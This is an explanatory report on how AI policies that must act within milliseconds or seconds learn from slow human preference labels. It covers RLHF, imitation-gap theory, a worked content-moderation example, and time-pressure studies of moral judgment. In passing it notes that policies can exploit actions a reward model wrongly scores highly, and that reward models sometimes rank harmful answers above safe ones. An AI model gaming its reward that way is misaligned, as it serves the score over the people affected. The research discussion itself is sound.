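# Training fast-acting AI on slow human judgments

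## Labels made slowly and policies that act fast

Developers usually train AI assistants partly on human judgments. A person, called a *rater*, compares two answers from a model and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like it. The rater can reread, look things up and think again, but the trained system often can't. It may have a tenth of a second to block a message or turn a steering wheel, or about a second to answer someone on the phone. This difference in thinking time raises questions for several fields. Machine learning researchers ask what a fast system learns from slow judgments, and psychologists ask whether people judge differently in a hurry. If they do, someone has to decide whether the machine should follow the hurried judgment or the slow one.

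A voice assistant has to answer a distressed caller quickly, but the experts who help train it can make their judgments without keeping a caller waiting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and some gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

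In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's voice feature. It listens and speaks at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it chooses "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Counting dictation, more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. Suppose one of them says she can't go on, and then falls silent. Within about a second the model must either stay silent or speak, and if it speaks, its first words have to be right.

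According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-Live for safety with the same infrastructure as its flagship text models, on data that came partly from human trainers. The card describes those data only in general terms, so the clinicians' ratings could plausibly have been used directly in GPT-Live's training, but this is undocumented. GPT-Live-1 did fairly well on spoken prompts that OpenAI picked because the previous voice models handled them badly. It scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from its predecessor's 0.89, and 0.90 on mental health, the same as before. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop within statistical noise. But OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Live able to hand hard questions to a slower model, so the scores reflect the performance of both models together.

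### How a judgment becomes a reward

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. The developer samples two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Each such record is a *preference label*.
2. The developer fits a second network, the *reward model*, to the labels, so that it gives any output a score.
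3. The developer adjusts the *policy*, the system that will act, so that its outputs score well.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of an online course on RLHF, calls "the backbone of reward modeling". For a prompt *x* and outputs *A* and *B* with rewards *r*, it sets the probability that a rater prefers *A* at

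$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training raises the score of each winner relative to its loser until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The third step then typically maximises

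$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

which is the policy's average reward minus a penalty for drifting far from the model π₀ that it started as.

A rater may spend four seconds or forty minutes on a comparison in the first step, but the label looks the same in the file, and neither formula has a term for the time spent. If someone would pick *B* at a glance and *A* after a second reading, the reward model fits whichever choice the developer recorded. A *reflective label*, which a rater gives with ample time to think, affects the scores as much as a *hurried label*, which comes from time pressure or habit. Some projects collect more than a bare choice. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale from strong preference one way to strong preference the other, but Lambert notes that in practice almost everyone reduces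 such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Nothing in the third step records how long the policy will have to act, either.

The reward model is the first fast component in this chain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook on quick decision models, groups reward models with spam filters and search rankers because most reward models turn an input into a score in a single pass through the network. So even a policy with plenty of time to reason may have learned from a quick estimate of what a careful rater would have preferred.

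### Policies that cannot wait

A *fast policy* either acts under a tight time limit or answers without intermediate reasoning steps. The quickest ones in wide use are safety filters, which check a chatbot's requests and replies and flag the harmful ones. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 29 to 244 milliseconds per input for filters that output a verdict directly, and 425 to 792 for filters that wrote out their reasons first. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a model that is already running, can be faster still. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), stand-alone filters needed 50 to 90 milliseconds, while a probe added about 4 milliseconds. Routing models, which choose the tool or model that should handle a request, are similarly fast. Roitman gives 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised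 decision models, against half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

Voice agents have more time to respond, but the most common gap between speakers in human conversation is under 200 milliseconds. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiated freight rates, and measured the delay at the listener's end. The median was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two systems that chain speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. According to its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds, and most of the remaining delay came from sending audio to OpenAI's service and back. *SPEARBench* (2026), a test of how natural speech models sound, found average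 delays of 959 to 2,724 milliseconds between the end of a question and the model's answer, compared with 742 milliseconds for people in the same data.

Time limits are tighter for cars and robots, and written reasoning is the first thing developers cut. The driving model in *AUGUstus* (2026) plans a trajectory in 83 milliseconds on a real vehicle. It can also explain itself in words, but an explanation of 166 tokens (word fragments) takes about 4.5 seconds, so its developers turn explanations off when speed matters. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), which put an arm on a four-legged robot, also deployed its model without reasoning because the reasoning version was too slow for continuous control. A humanoid controller in *Language-Forcing* (2026) needs 91 milliseconds from input to planned action. Many of these controllers learn from demonstrations rather than preference labels, so they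 are at the edge of this report's subject, but they show how deadlines affect design.

The last kind is a general language model in *direct mode*, where it answers without first writing out its reasoning. In its developer guide to reasoning models, OpenAI recommends the effort setting "none" for latency-critical work such as voice and classification, and "low" where some reasoning is worth a modest delay. Its newest flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, don't accept "none", so direct mode now belongs mostly to older and smaller models. Direct mode still involves some delay. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the wait for the first token with reasoning off in four GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, and its fitted curves start at about 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, before any delay from the length of the prompt. "Low" effort covers a wide range of speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists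 0.19 seconds as the shortest time to a first answer token, from the small model Tiny Aya Global, whereas GPT-6 Luna at low effort averages 0.6 minutes per task on a demanding benchmark, the lowest time per task in the comparison.

### What separates the rater from the policy

At least four things, including speed, differ between when a rater makes a judgment and when the AI acts, and each can change without the others.

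An obvious difference is time to compute, which in a network is better measured by the number of steps between input and output than by seconds. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took a driving model that reasons in words before it acts and cut its time per decision from 717 to 151 milliseconds, largely by removing repeated and wasted computation. Accuracy barely changed. A person who had to decide in a fifth of the time would have to leave out some of the thinking.

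The second difference is in the information available to the rater and the model. A rater sees both complete answers and can check a fact before choosing, while a voice model starts speaking before the caller has finished the story. A learner that copies a better-informed teacher can do worse than one that accounts for its missing information, a loss theorists call the *imitation gap*. The model can also have the advantage. Uberti and Malkani (2026) point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that older systems lost cues such as tone and pacing because they turned speech into text first. A rater who works from a transcript misses the same cues. GPT-Live receives the sound itself, so it may have better evidence than that rater of how frightened the caller is, even if it has less time.

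Counsellors and the people who label their calls also differ in emotional involvement. A counsellor on a crisis line hears a caller's voice shake and has to keep her own steady, while someone who reads the transcript the next day does not. The voice model has no physical stress response, though it learned from a great deal of text by people who were upset when they wrote it. This matters when psychology experiments are used as evidence about machines, because time pressure can raise people's stress as well as cut short their thinking, and only the shorter thinking has a clear counterpart in a network.

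Delay also matters less for a rater than for a system that acts in real time. An extra minute on a comparison costs a minute's wages, but a robot keeps moving while its model computes. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) explains that by the time a plan based on the robot's starting position is ready, the robot is somewhere else, so the movement misses. A bigger model may therefore interpret the instruction better and still act worse. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels a little over a metre in the 83 milliseconds that *AUGUstus* needs for a trajectory, and more than 60 metres in the 4.5 seconds it needs for an explanation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents in health care, warns that callers interrupt a slow agent more often or disengage.

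So the best action under a deadline may differ from the answer a rater would prefer on paper. An immediate "I'm here" could serve the silent caller better than a clinician's ideal paragraph three seconds later, but a rater who compares two finished texts has no chance to record that. A fast system can also hold back from speaking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems.

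### Dual-process theory and two cautions

Much of the worry about the mismatch comes from *dual-process theory*, the view in psychology that judgment draws on two kinds of process. One is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, and the other is slow, effortful and open to introspection. Stanovich and West named them System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the names famous. On this view, a hurried person relies on System 1, whereas a person with time can use System 2 to check and sometimes override the first impression. Roitman summarises several critics who doubt that the mind divides so neatly. Among them, Keren and Schul argue that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together, since a process can be fast and deliberate, or slow and automatic.

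Applied simply to AI, the theory suggests that people use System 2 to write the labels and a machine version of System 1 acts on them, but both claims need checking.

Labels may involve no reflection at all, and the clinicians' reviews are at one extreme of a wide range. Lambert describes how companies also collect preferences by showing users two ChatGPT answers side by side in the middle of their own work, or by offering a thumbs-up button that yields a single bit. When a label comes from a quick click, the mismatch shrinks and can even reverse, because a model that reasons for half a minute has probably spent longer on the answer than the user spent judging it. Lambert also stresses that preferences drift during and after labeling, and the clinicians' rate of agreement shows that more time doesn't guarantee a settled verdict.

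A network's single pass can be compared to human intuition. Roitman, who uses "System 1" as the name for a whole class of models, calls this a conceptual analogy and denies that networks reproduce human dual-process cognition. The analogy is loose enough that experts classify the same machines differently. Roitman counts large language models as System 2 because they write their answers out step by step, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that deep learning mostly does System 1 processing. A hurried person could judge more carefully with more time, but a filter that answers in 30 milliseconds has only what it learned in training. If each of its labels took an hour of deliberation, the filter may reproduce the considered verdict, or it may have learned a superficial cue that usually accompanied that verdict. Which it does depends on the network, the task and the labels,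 and experiments on hurried people can't settle it.

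## What a fast policy learns from slow labels, in theory

The best-developed theory relevant here concerns a *student* that learns by copying a *teacher* who can see more than the student. It precisely predicts what the student will end up doing, which is often something no sensible person in the student's position would do.

### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a student agent that starts in the middle of a corridor, with its goal equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can only see a short distance. The student should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, and the student can't see which case it is in. A student that copies the teacher as closely as possible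 therefore steps left or right at random until it happens to get close enough to see an end.

If there are ten cells on each side and the student can see one cell ahead, the sensible search takes 19 steps on average. The copying student takes 91, because a random walk needs 81 steps on average to get within sight of an end.

In general, if *S* is the full situation and *o* = *f*(*S*) is the part that the student observes, perfect imitation produces

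$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

So the student does what the teacher would do, averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student. Weihs and colleagues show how large the resulting imitation gap can be with an example of four doors. One door has a combination lock and is worth 1 point. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two lose 2 points, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows where the good door is and opens it. A student that copies this picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It never learns the combination, which would guarantee 1 point, because the teacher never uses the lock.

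Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for avoiding the gap entirely:

$$a^{T} \perp o^{T} \mid o^{S}$$

Here *a*ᵀ is the teacher's action, and *o*ᵀ and *o*ˢ are what the teacher and the student observe. The condition means that once you know what the student observes, also knowing what the teacher observes doesn't help you predict the teacher's action. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look the same to the student, some error will remain however many demonstrations the student gets.

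In one test by Mammadov and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell and never has to turn around, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it. Students that copied the teacher by ordinary supervised learning reached the goal in 12% of runs. Students that learned by trial and error from the same limited view always reached it, so that view was enough for the task. When the copying students were given the teacher's view, they matched the teacher or came close, which supports the explanation that missing information caused the failures. *RAIL* restricts the teacher from the start to information that the student can also recover. Students of these teachers reached the goal in every run, though the method has no formal guarantee.

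Sometimes nobody can retrain the teacher or supply a reward for trial and error. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a version of an old puzzle. One door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The teacher knows where the gold is and always opens that door. A student that copies the teacher without that knowledge opens a door at random and averages −45. An agent that first listens at the doors, for a penalty of 1, earns 9 if its hearing is perfect. Both figures ignore discounting of later rewards.

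Their method infers from the demonstrations what the teacher is trying to achieve, adds an assumption about the cost of exploring, and then computes the best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. The assumption is essential because the teacher never listens, so its demonstrations can't show whether listening is safe or how much of it is worthwhile. The agent listens too little if the assumed cost is too high, and if exploring is valued as highly as finding the gold, it listens forever and never opens a door. In the experiments, Vuorio and colleagues also specified in advance where exploration was possible, which a developer may not know in a harder problem.

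For a voice assistant, the equivalent of listening at the door might be asking a clarifying question, pausing briefly or transferring the user to a human. A rater who has the whole transcript and plenty of time to read it doesn't need to do any of these.

### How far missing computation resembles missing information

All three works are about students who lack information. A safety filter usually receives the same message that the rater read, and lacks only the time to work out what the message implies.

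To an agent with limited computation, though, a fact it can't compute in time can be as unpredictable as one it can't see. Cryptography has the clearest examples. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a longer string of *n* bits. By the classical measure of information, the string contains only *k* bits of uncertainty, because the seed determines all of it. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the generator is secure, nearly all *n* bits are random to any observer limited to polynomial time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) describes how computation can "create usable information", for example when someone decrypts an intercepted message. A student with no time to decrypt could therefore learn only averages from a teacher who decrypts first. Finzi and colleagues suggest that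 milder differences in computation may matter in machine learning too, such as the one between a network with a fixed number of steps and a model that can write out a chain of thought.

The averaging formula extends to this case. Let φ(*x*) stand for everything a network computes about an input *x* before its deadline. If its last step could turn φ(*x*) into any decision, perfect imitation would give it the teacher's average over all inputs with the same φ(*x*).

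But φ isn't fixed. Training changes what a network computes, and it can store in the weights much of the work that the rater did slowly. An experienced doctor may likewise recognise at a glance what once took her an hour to work out. Training can therefore sometimes make up for missing computation, but not for missing information. Even some missing computation is probably out of reach, since nobody expects to learn decryption by looking at enough examples. The formula also assumes that the student can represent any rule based on what it has. A real network can't, so instead of settling on an average, it may follow a superficial cue and be confidently wrong about a whole group of cases.

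Experiments on language models come close to testing the computational version. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to maths problems with and without access to a full solution. Because the solution follows from the problem, it mostly gives the model computation that someone has already done. Access to the solution raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 98%, shortened its answers from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and reduced its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 183 per answer to 9.

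Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, was 55% before this training, 51% after training on unaided answers, and 20% after training on answers written with the solution at hand. Although the latter answers were correct, the model learned from them to write as if it already knew where the argument was going, and it lost the habit of checking its work. These answers were also much shorter, so some of the drop in score may come from learning to do less work.

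Other results are mixed. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such training, describes the same extra information harming models that reason at length by up to 17% while helping ordinary instruction-tuned models. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a teacher with the solution picked better ways to continue from a mistake for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, raising its success rate from 57% to 63%. The teacher made no reliable difference for models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

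### A worked example

A small constructed case lets us calculate what a fast policy would learn. A filter checks messages that look alike at a glance. Of these, 60% are jokes between friends (type A) and 40% are real threats (type B). The filter should leave jokes up (action 1) and remove threats (action 2). The reward is 1 for the right action and −2 for the wrong one. The filter can also hand the message to a human moderator, which is safe but slow, so the reward is 0.5.

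A rater with ten minutes reads the thread, works out the type, and names the right action every time. If she acted herself, she would score 1 per message. She never names handing off as the best response, because another action is always better once she knows the type.

The filter has to respond before it can tell a joke from a threat. Its options are as follows.

| What the filter does | Average payoff per message |
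|---|---|
| Copies the labels: leaves up 60% and removes 40%, regardless of type | 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × (−2) = −0.44 |
| Always leaves the message up | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Always removes it | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8 |
| Always hands off | 0.5 |

0.52 is the chance that a random choice with these frequencies fits the type (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Copying the labels faithfully does worse than always leaving messages up, and both do worse than handing off. More labels wouldn't change this, because none of them would show which option is best for the filter.

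If the filter were correct with probability *p*, the expected score for acting would be *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2. That is more than 0.5 only when *p* is above five sixths, so the filter should act on its own only when it's at least that sure (about 83%). The rater's labels contain no information about this threshold, because she is always sure.

### The same example with comparisons

In RLHF, raters compare pairs of actions rather than name one, and handing off can win some of the comparisons. For a joke, the rater prefers leaving it up to handing off, and handing off to removing it. For a threat, her order is reversed. If a reward model can't distinguish jokes from threats, it is fitted to pooled comparisons in which leaving up beats handing off, handing off beats removing, and leaving up beats removing, each 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of about 0.27 for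 leaving up, 0 for handing off and −0.27 for removing. A filter that maximises this score leaves everything up and averages −0.2.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result behind this. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or, in this example, the type of message. With hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning a comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as an established property of the common RLHF objectives.

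Borda counts ignore how much an option wins or loses by. Mistaking a threat for a joke loses 2.5 points compared with handing off, and handing off a joke loses only half a point, but each comparison produces one label regardless of the size of the loss. If the penalty for a wrong action were 0 instead of −2, every label would stay the same, but leaving everything up would average 0.6 and really would beat handing off. The same labels fit both cases, so no method that uses only these labels can tell which policy is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover how the options rank by average value, let alone the values themselves.

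*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) extends the point to choosing between whole models. It proves that no algorithm that uses only the order of answers can always find the best model from a given set. For example, a model that improves the style of two answers would win more comparisons than one that corrects a dangerous medical error in a third.

A reward model that has time to distinguish jokes from threats doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the rater never makes a mistake, her comparisons still show only the order of the three options, and a standard regularised fit spaces them evenly, say at 1, 0 and −1. The filter can't distinguish jokes from threats, so over many training cases it gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for leaving messages up and 0 for handing them off. It therefore still learns to leave everything up. Training leads the filter to hand messages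 off only if the reward model also recovers the real values (1, 0.5 and −2), because handing off then gets a higher average reward.

The developer can ask raters directly for the sizes of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a model fitted by least squares to numerical scores does converge on the averages, even without access to the hidden context. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Raters said this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a Bradley–Terry model, although the comparison favors the model that was trained to predict payments.

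Raters' mistakes can also reveal how much better one option is than another. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people confuse close options more often than distant ones, so it can infer the distance from the frequency of mistakes. If raters made exactly the mistakes that the model assumes, with these payoffs as the rewards, they would prefer leaving a joke up to handing it off only 62% of the time, but would prefer handing off a threat to leaving it up 92% of the time. Handing off would then win 60% of its comparisons with leaving up, and even a reward model that couldn't distinguish jokes from threats would rank it first. That reward model would return to the wrong ranking if raters got the close call on jokes right more than seven times in eight. A developer can therefore learn less about the stakes from careful labels than from sloppy ones, at least when raters' mistakes depend on the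 stakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

Another approach keeps the comparisons but learns a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. In the example, leaving up would get a wide range and handing off a narrow one, so a cautious rule that ranks options by the low end of their ranges would hand off. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was only two points lower. However, the cautious rule doesn't account for the stakes. If the reward for a wrong action were 0, the rule would still hand everything off, which would be a mistake.

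### Copying actions and learning rewards

The best action depends on what the agent can do, so a label that names an action reflects the abilities of the person who chose it. A reward for the result doesn't reflect those abilities, because letting a threat through matters just as much to the people in the conversation whether a slow rater or a fast filter does it. A policy that learns from such rewards can find actions that no rater recommended, such as handing off the case.

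This only works if training reproduces the limits under which the policy will act. A model that practises with long written reasoning and then runs without it has learned what is best for a model that has time to reason. The policy must also be able to try the alternative during training. If the training system only offers "leave up" and "remove", the policy averages −0.2 even with perfect rewards. A policy that searches for high scores will also find actions that the reward model wrongly scores highly, a risk that plain copying mostly avoids.

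That last risk is part of what makes imitation attractive as a safety measure. Arbital's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The essay finds the idea more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed. One objection is that the user has inputs the machine lacks. The essay considers this one of the less serious objections because predicting the user already accounts for the difference. In the worked example, however, this difference causes the failure. The filter predicts the rater well, at 60% to 40%, but acting on the prediction earns −0.44.

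Developers can also combine the two approaches. Weihs and colleagues train an extra part of the network purely to imitate the teacher. Wherever it succeeds, the student copies, and wherever it fails, the student learns from reward. The weight on imitation in a situation *s* is

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where *d*(*s*) measures how far the imitation is from the teacher's choice, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. In the game with the doors, pure imitation averaged −0.59 and pure reward learning 0, while the combination earned the full 1. On a test of navigation to a given point in realistic 3D buildings, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for reward learning. When the target was a type of object, though, reward learning alone finished slightly ahead, at 32% to 30%.

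In principle, the method suits the mismatch well. A filter could copy reflective labels on the messages it can classify at a glance and learn from the consequences of its decisions on the rest. But it needs a trustworthy reward for the rest, and a quick reward model is most likely to be wrong on those messages.

### What raters believe about the agent

Raters could also take the policy's limits into account when they label. To some extent they may already do so, since judging part of a task often means imagining how it will continue. For example, if a robot has to travel beside a cliff, a rater who believes it never stumbles may prefer the short path along the edge, while one who expects it to stumble may prefer a detour, even though both want it to arrive safely.

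*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) builds this into a model of preference labels. The standard regret-based model assumes a rater imagines perfect behaviour from the current point onward. The new model instead uses the rater's own belief about the agent, which may come from its current behaviour, experience with similar machines or a guess about the best it could do. Formally, the belief is a Q-function, the total reward expected if the agent takes a certain action now and then carries on as the rater imagines.

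According to the theory, the beliefs that would produce the best policy after training are accurate beliefs about what the agent will be capable of.

In an experiment with human participants, priming them to think differently about an agent's abilities changed their preferences, so such beliefs can influence labels. The effect may be smaller in ordinary labeling work, where nobody primes the raters.

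In synthetic experiments on what raters should assume about the agent's abilities, assuming an optimal agent was often not the best choice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends bringing raters' beliefs closer to the agent's real abilities.

In a parallel case from robotics, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (*To Distill or Decide?*, 2025) trained simulated walking robots to copy experts that had information the robots lacked. Adding motor noise to an expert's training could produce better students than training the expert for exactly the target conditions. An expert trained with noise probably leaves wider margins for error, which a student with less information needs.

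Applying this to the filter would mean telling the rater that the filter can't distinguish jokes from threats, and asking which habit she would want it to have. She might then choose handing off, even for a message she knows is a joke. This goes a little beyond the 2025 theory, which concerns what the agent does next, because the filter's task ends with one action. A drawback is that the rater has little idea what a network can work out in 30 milliseconds, so her label would depend partly on a guess. A better filter trained on the old labels a year later would learn to hand off messages it could have handled.

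### When the mismatch vanishes

None of this matters if the fast policy can represent the slow answer. The computational counterpart of the zero-gap condition in *RAIL* is that the rater's verdict depends only on things the policy can compute before its deadline. Even if the rater needed an hour to find the answer, that time is irrelevant once training has found a quick way to compute it. Successful distillation, where a fast network learns to reproduce a slow process, relies on this.

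Theorists call it *misspecification* when no policy available to the student matches the teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that the number of demonstrations needn't be the obstacle. But it also constructs tasks in which the number of expert queries needed to find even a fairly good policy is proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can grow exponentially with the length of the task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds a similar limit for models that write one token at a time. In the worst case, efficient training may leave them with an error many times larger than the smallest achievable error, and this ratio grows with the length of the output. Neither result shows how often practical tasks are this hard.

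Most real policies will probably be somewhere in between. Suppose the filter learns a quick cue that identifies the type correctly 80% of the time, for jokes and threats alike. When the cue indicates a joke, it is right with 86% probability, and the filter should leave the message up. When it indicates a threat, it is right with only 73% probability, and the filter should hand off. This policy earns 0.54 per message, slightly more than always handing off. If the cue identifies the type correctly 90% of the time, the probability of being right is above the 83% threshold for both jokes and threats, so the filter should never hand off, and it earns 0.70. With a perfect cue it earns 1, the same as the rater with her ten minutes, and copying her labels is then its best policy.

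## Experiments on moral dilemmas under time pressure

The discussion so far has been about whether a fast policy can match a rater's slow verdict. But raters may also reach different verdicts when they have less time. If so, a developer who hurries them will train a different policy. Otherwise, hurried labels are about as good as reflective ones and cost less.

Psychologists have tested this mostly with *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and you can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Accepting the harm for the greater good counts as a *utilitarian* judgment, and rejecting it because a rule forbids it counts as a *deontological* one. Most people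 approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although both would kill one person to save five.

### Greene's dual-process model

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains this difference with a version of dual-process theory. The thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong, automatic aversion, which few people override. The thought of flipping a switch sets off a weaker aversion or none, so people usually judge by reasoning slowly about harms and benefits. On this model, fast processes tend to produce deontological judgments and slow ones utilitarian judgments.

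Hurried people should therefore accept the harm less often, especially in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and bodily. Hurried raters would then teach a policy to stick to rules, while raters with time to think would teach it to accept harm to one person to benefit several.

Greene's early evidence included response times. In 2001 he and his colleagues found that people who approved of the harm in personal dilemmas took longer to answer than people who disapproved, as if they had to overcome something first. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, describe a reanalysis that traced the pattern to a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people accepted the harm, and the pattern disappeared when those dilemmas were removed. Even if the pattern had held, it would be ambiguous, because in a drift-diffusion model, where evidence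 builds up to a threshold, close decisions take longer whichever answer people choose.

Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in emotion. The patients accepted the harm in difficult personal dilemmas more often than healthy people did. This suggests that emotion affects people's answers, but it doesn't show that time does. To test that, experimenters have to change how much time or attention people have.

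### Ways to hurry a person

The simplest method is to set a deadline, but hurried participants may not finish reading the story, so a changed answer may come from misunderstanding it. Some experimenters therefore let people read at their own pace and apply the deadline only to the decision.

Many studies compare people who must answer before a deadline with people who must wait before answering. This widens the contrast between the groups, but researchers can't make people spend the wait thinking. If the groups' answers differ, it's also unclear whether the time pressure or the delay caused the difference.

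Cognitive load experiments occupy participants' attention instead of limiting their time. Participants might have to remember a pattern of dots or a string of digits while they judge a dilemma. If utilitarian judgments depend on effortful reasoning, load should make them slower or rarer.

In a two-response design, each person answers at once, usually under time pressure, and then answers again after thinking. This is the only one of the four methods that shows which people change their minds. But some may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which can make the effect of reflection look smaller than it is. The quick answer also always comes first, so the effect of anything else that happens between the two answers can be mistaken for an effect of the extra time.

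In other studies, researchers tell people to trust their gut or to think carefully, which encourages them to guess what the experimenter wants. In others, they tire or stress people beforehand. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) found that almost half of the experiments had no reported check that the method had worked.

### Early support for the model

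Greene and colleagues (2008) showed 82 people personal dilemmas that appeared on a screen letter by letter. Digits streamed past underneath, and people under cognitive load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The load slowed utilitarian judgments by about three quarters of a second but did not change the speed of deontological ones, which fits the dual-process model. But people under load made as many utilitarian judgments as people without it, so a developer who recorded only their choices would have seen no effect.

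Suter and Hertwig (2011) found in two experiments that hurried people gave more deontological answers to difficult personal dilemmas, but that haste had no effect on impersonal ones like the switch. They set time limits for 67 people in one experiment, and told 80 people in the other either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Cummins and Cummins (2012) also found fewer utilitarian judgments under time limits, in a series of experiments with 508 people.

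Trémolière and Bonnefon varied how many lives would be saved by killing one person. Cognitive load made people less willing to accept the killing when it would save five people, but made no difference when it would save 500. They took this to show that the benefit can be large enough for people to see it without effort. According to Quinlan and Cohen, other researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. The number of lives saved changed people's answers only when they were under load or in a hurry, so the hurried people were the ones responding to the consequences.

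### Larger experiments and conflicting results

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). They gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Under time pressure, 48.6% of answers were utilitarian, compared with 45.3% after the delay. This small difference goes against Greene's prediction and could easily be chance (p = 0.10). In a separate experiment with 311 people, the share was 46.0% under cognitive load and 50.7% without it, which fits the prediction but could also be chance.

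Many people probably had only a few seconds to decide within the 35-second limit, because the footbridge story and its question run to about 120 words, which take half a minute to read at an ordinary pace. To check their method, Tinghög and colleagues also had people choose between a bowl with 9 winning jellybeans out of 100 and one with 1 out of 10, a puzzle that tempts people into a quick mistake. Under time pressure, 33.8% picked the worse bowl, compared with 18.3% after a delay. But the limit for this puzzle was 7 seconds, so the check doesn't measure how much pressure people felt with the dilemmas.

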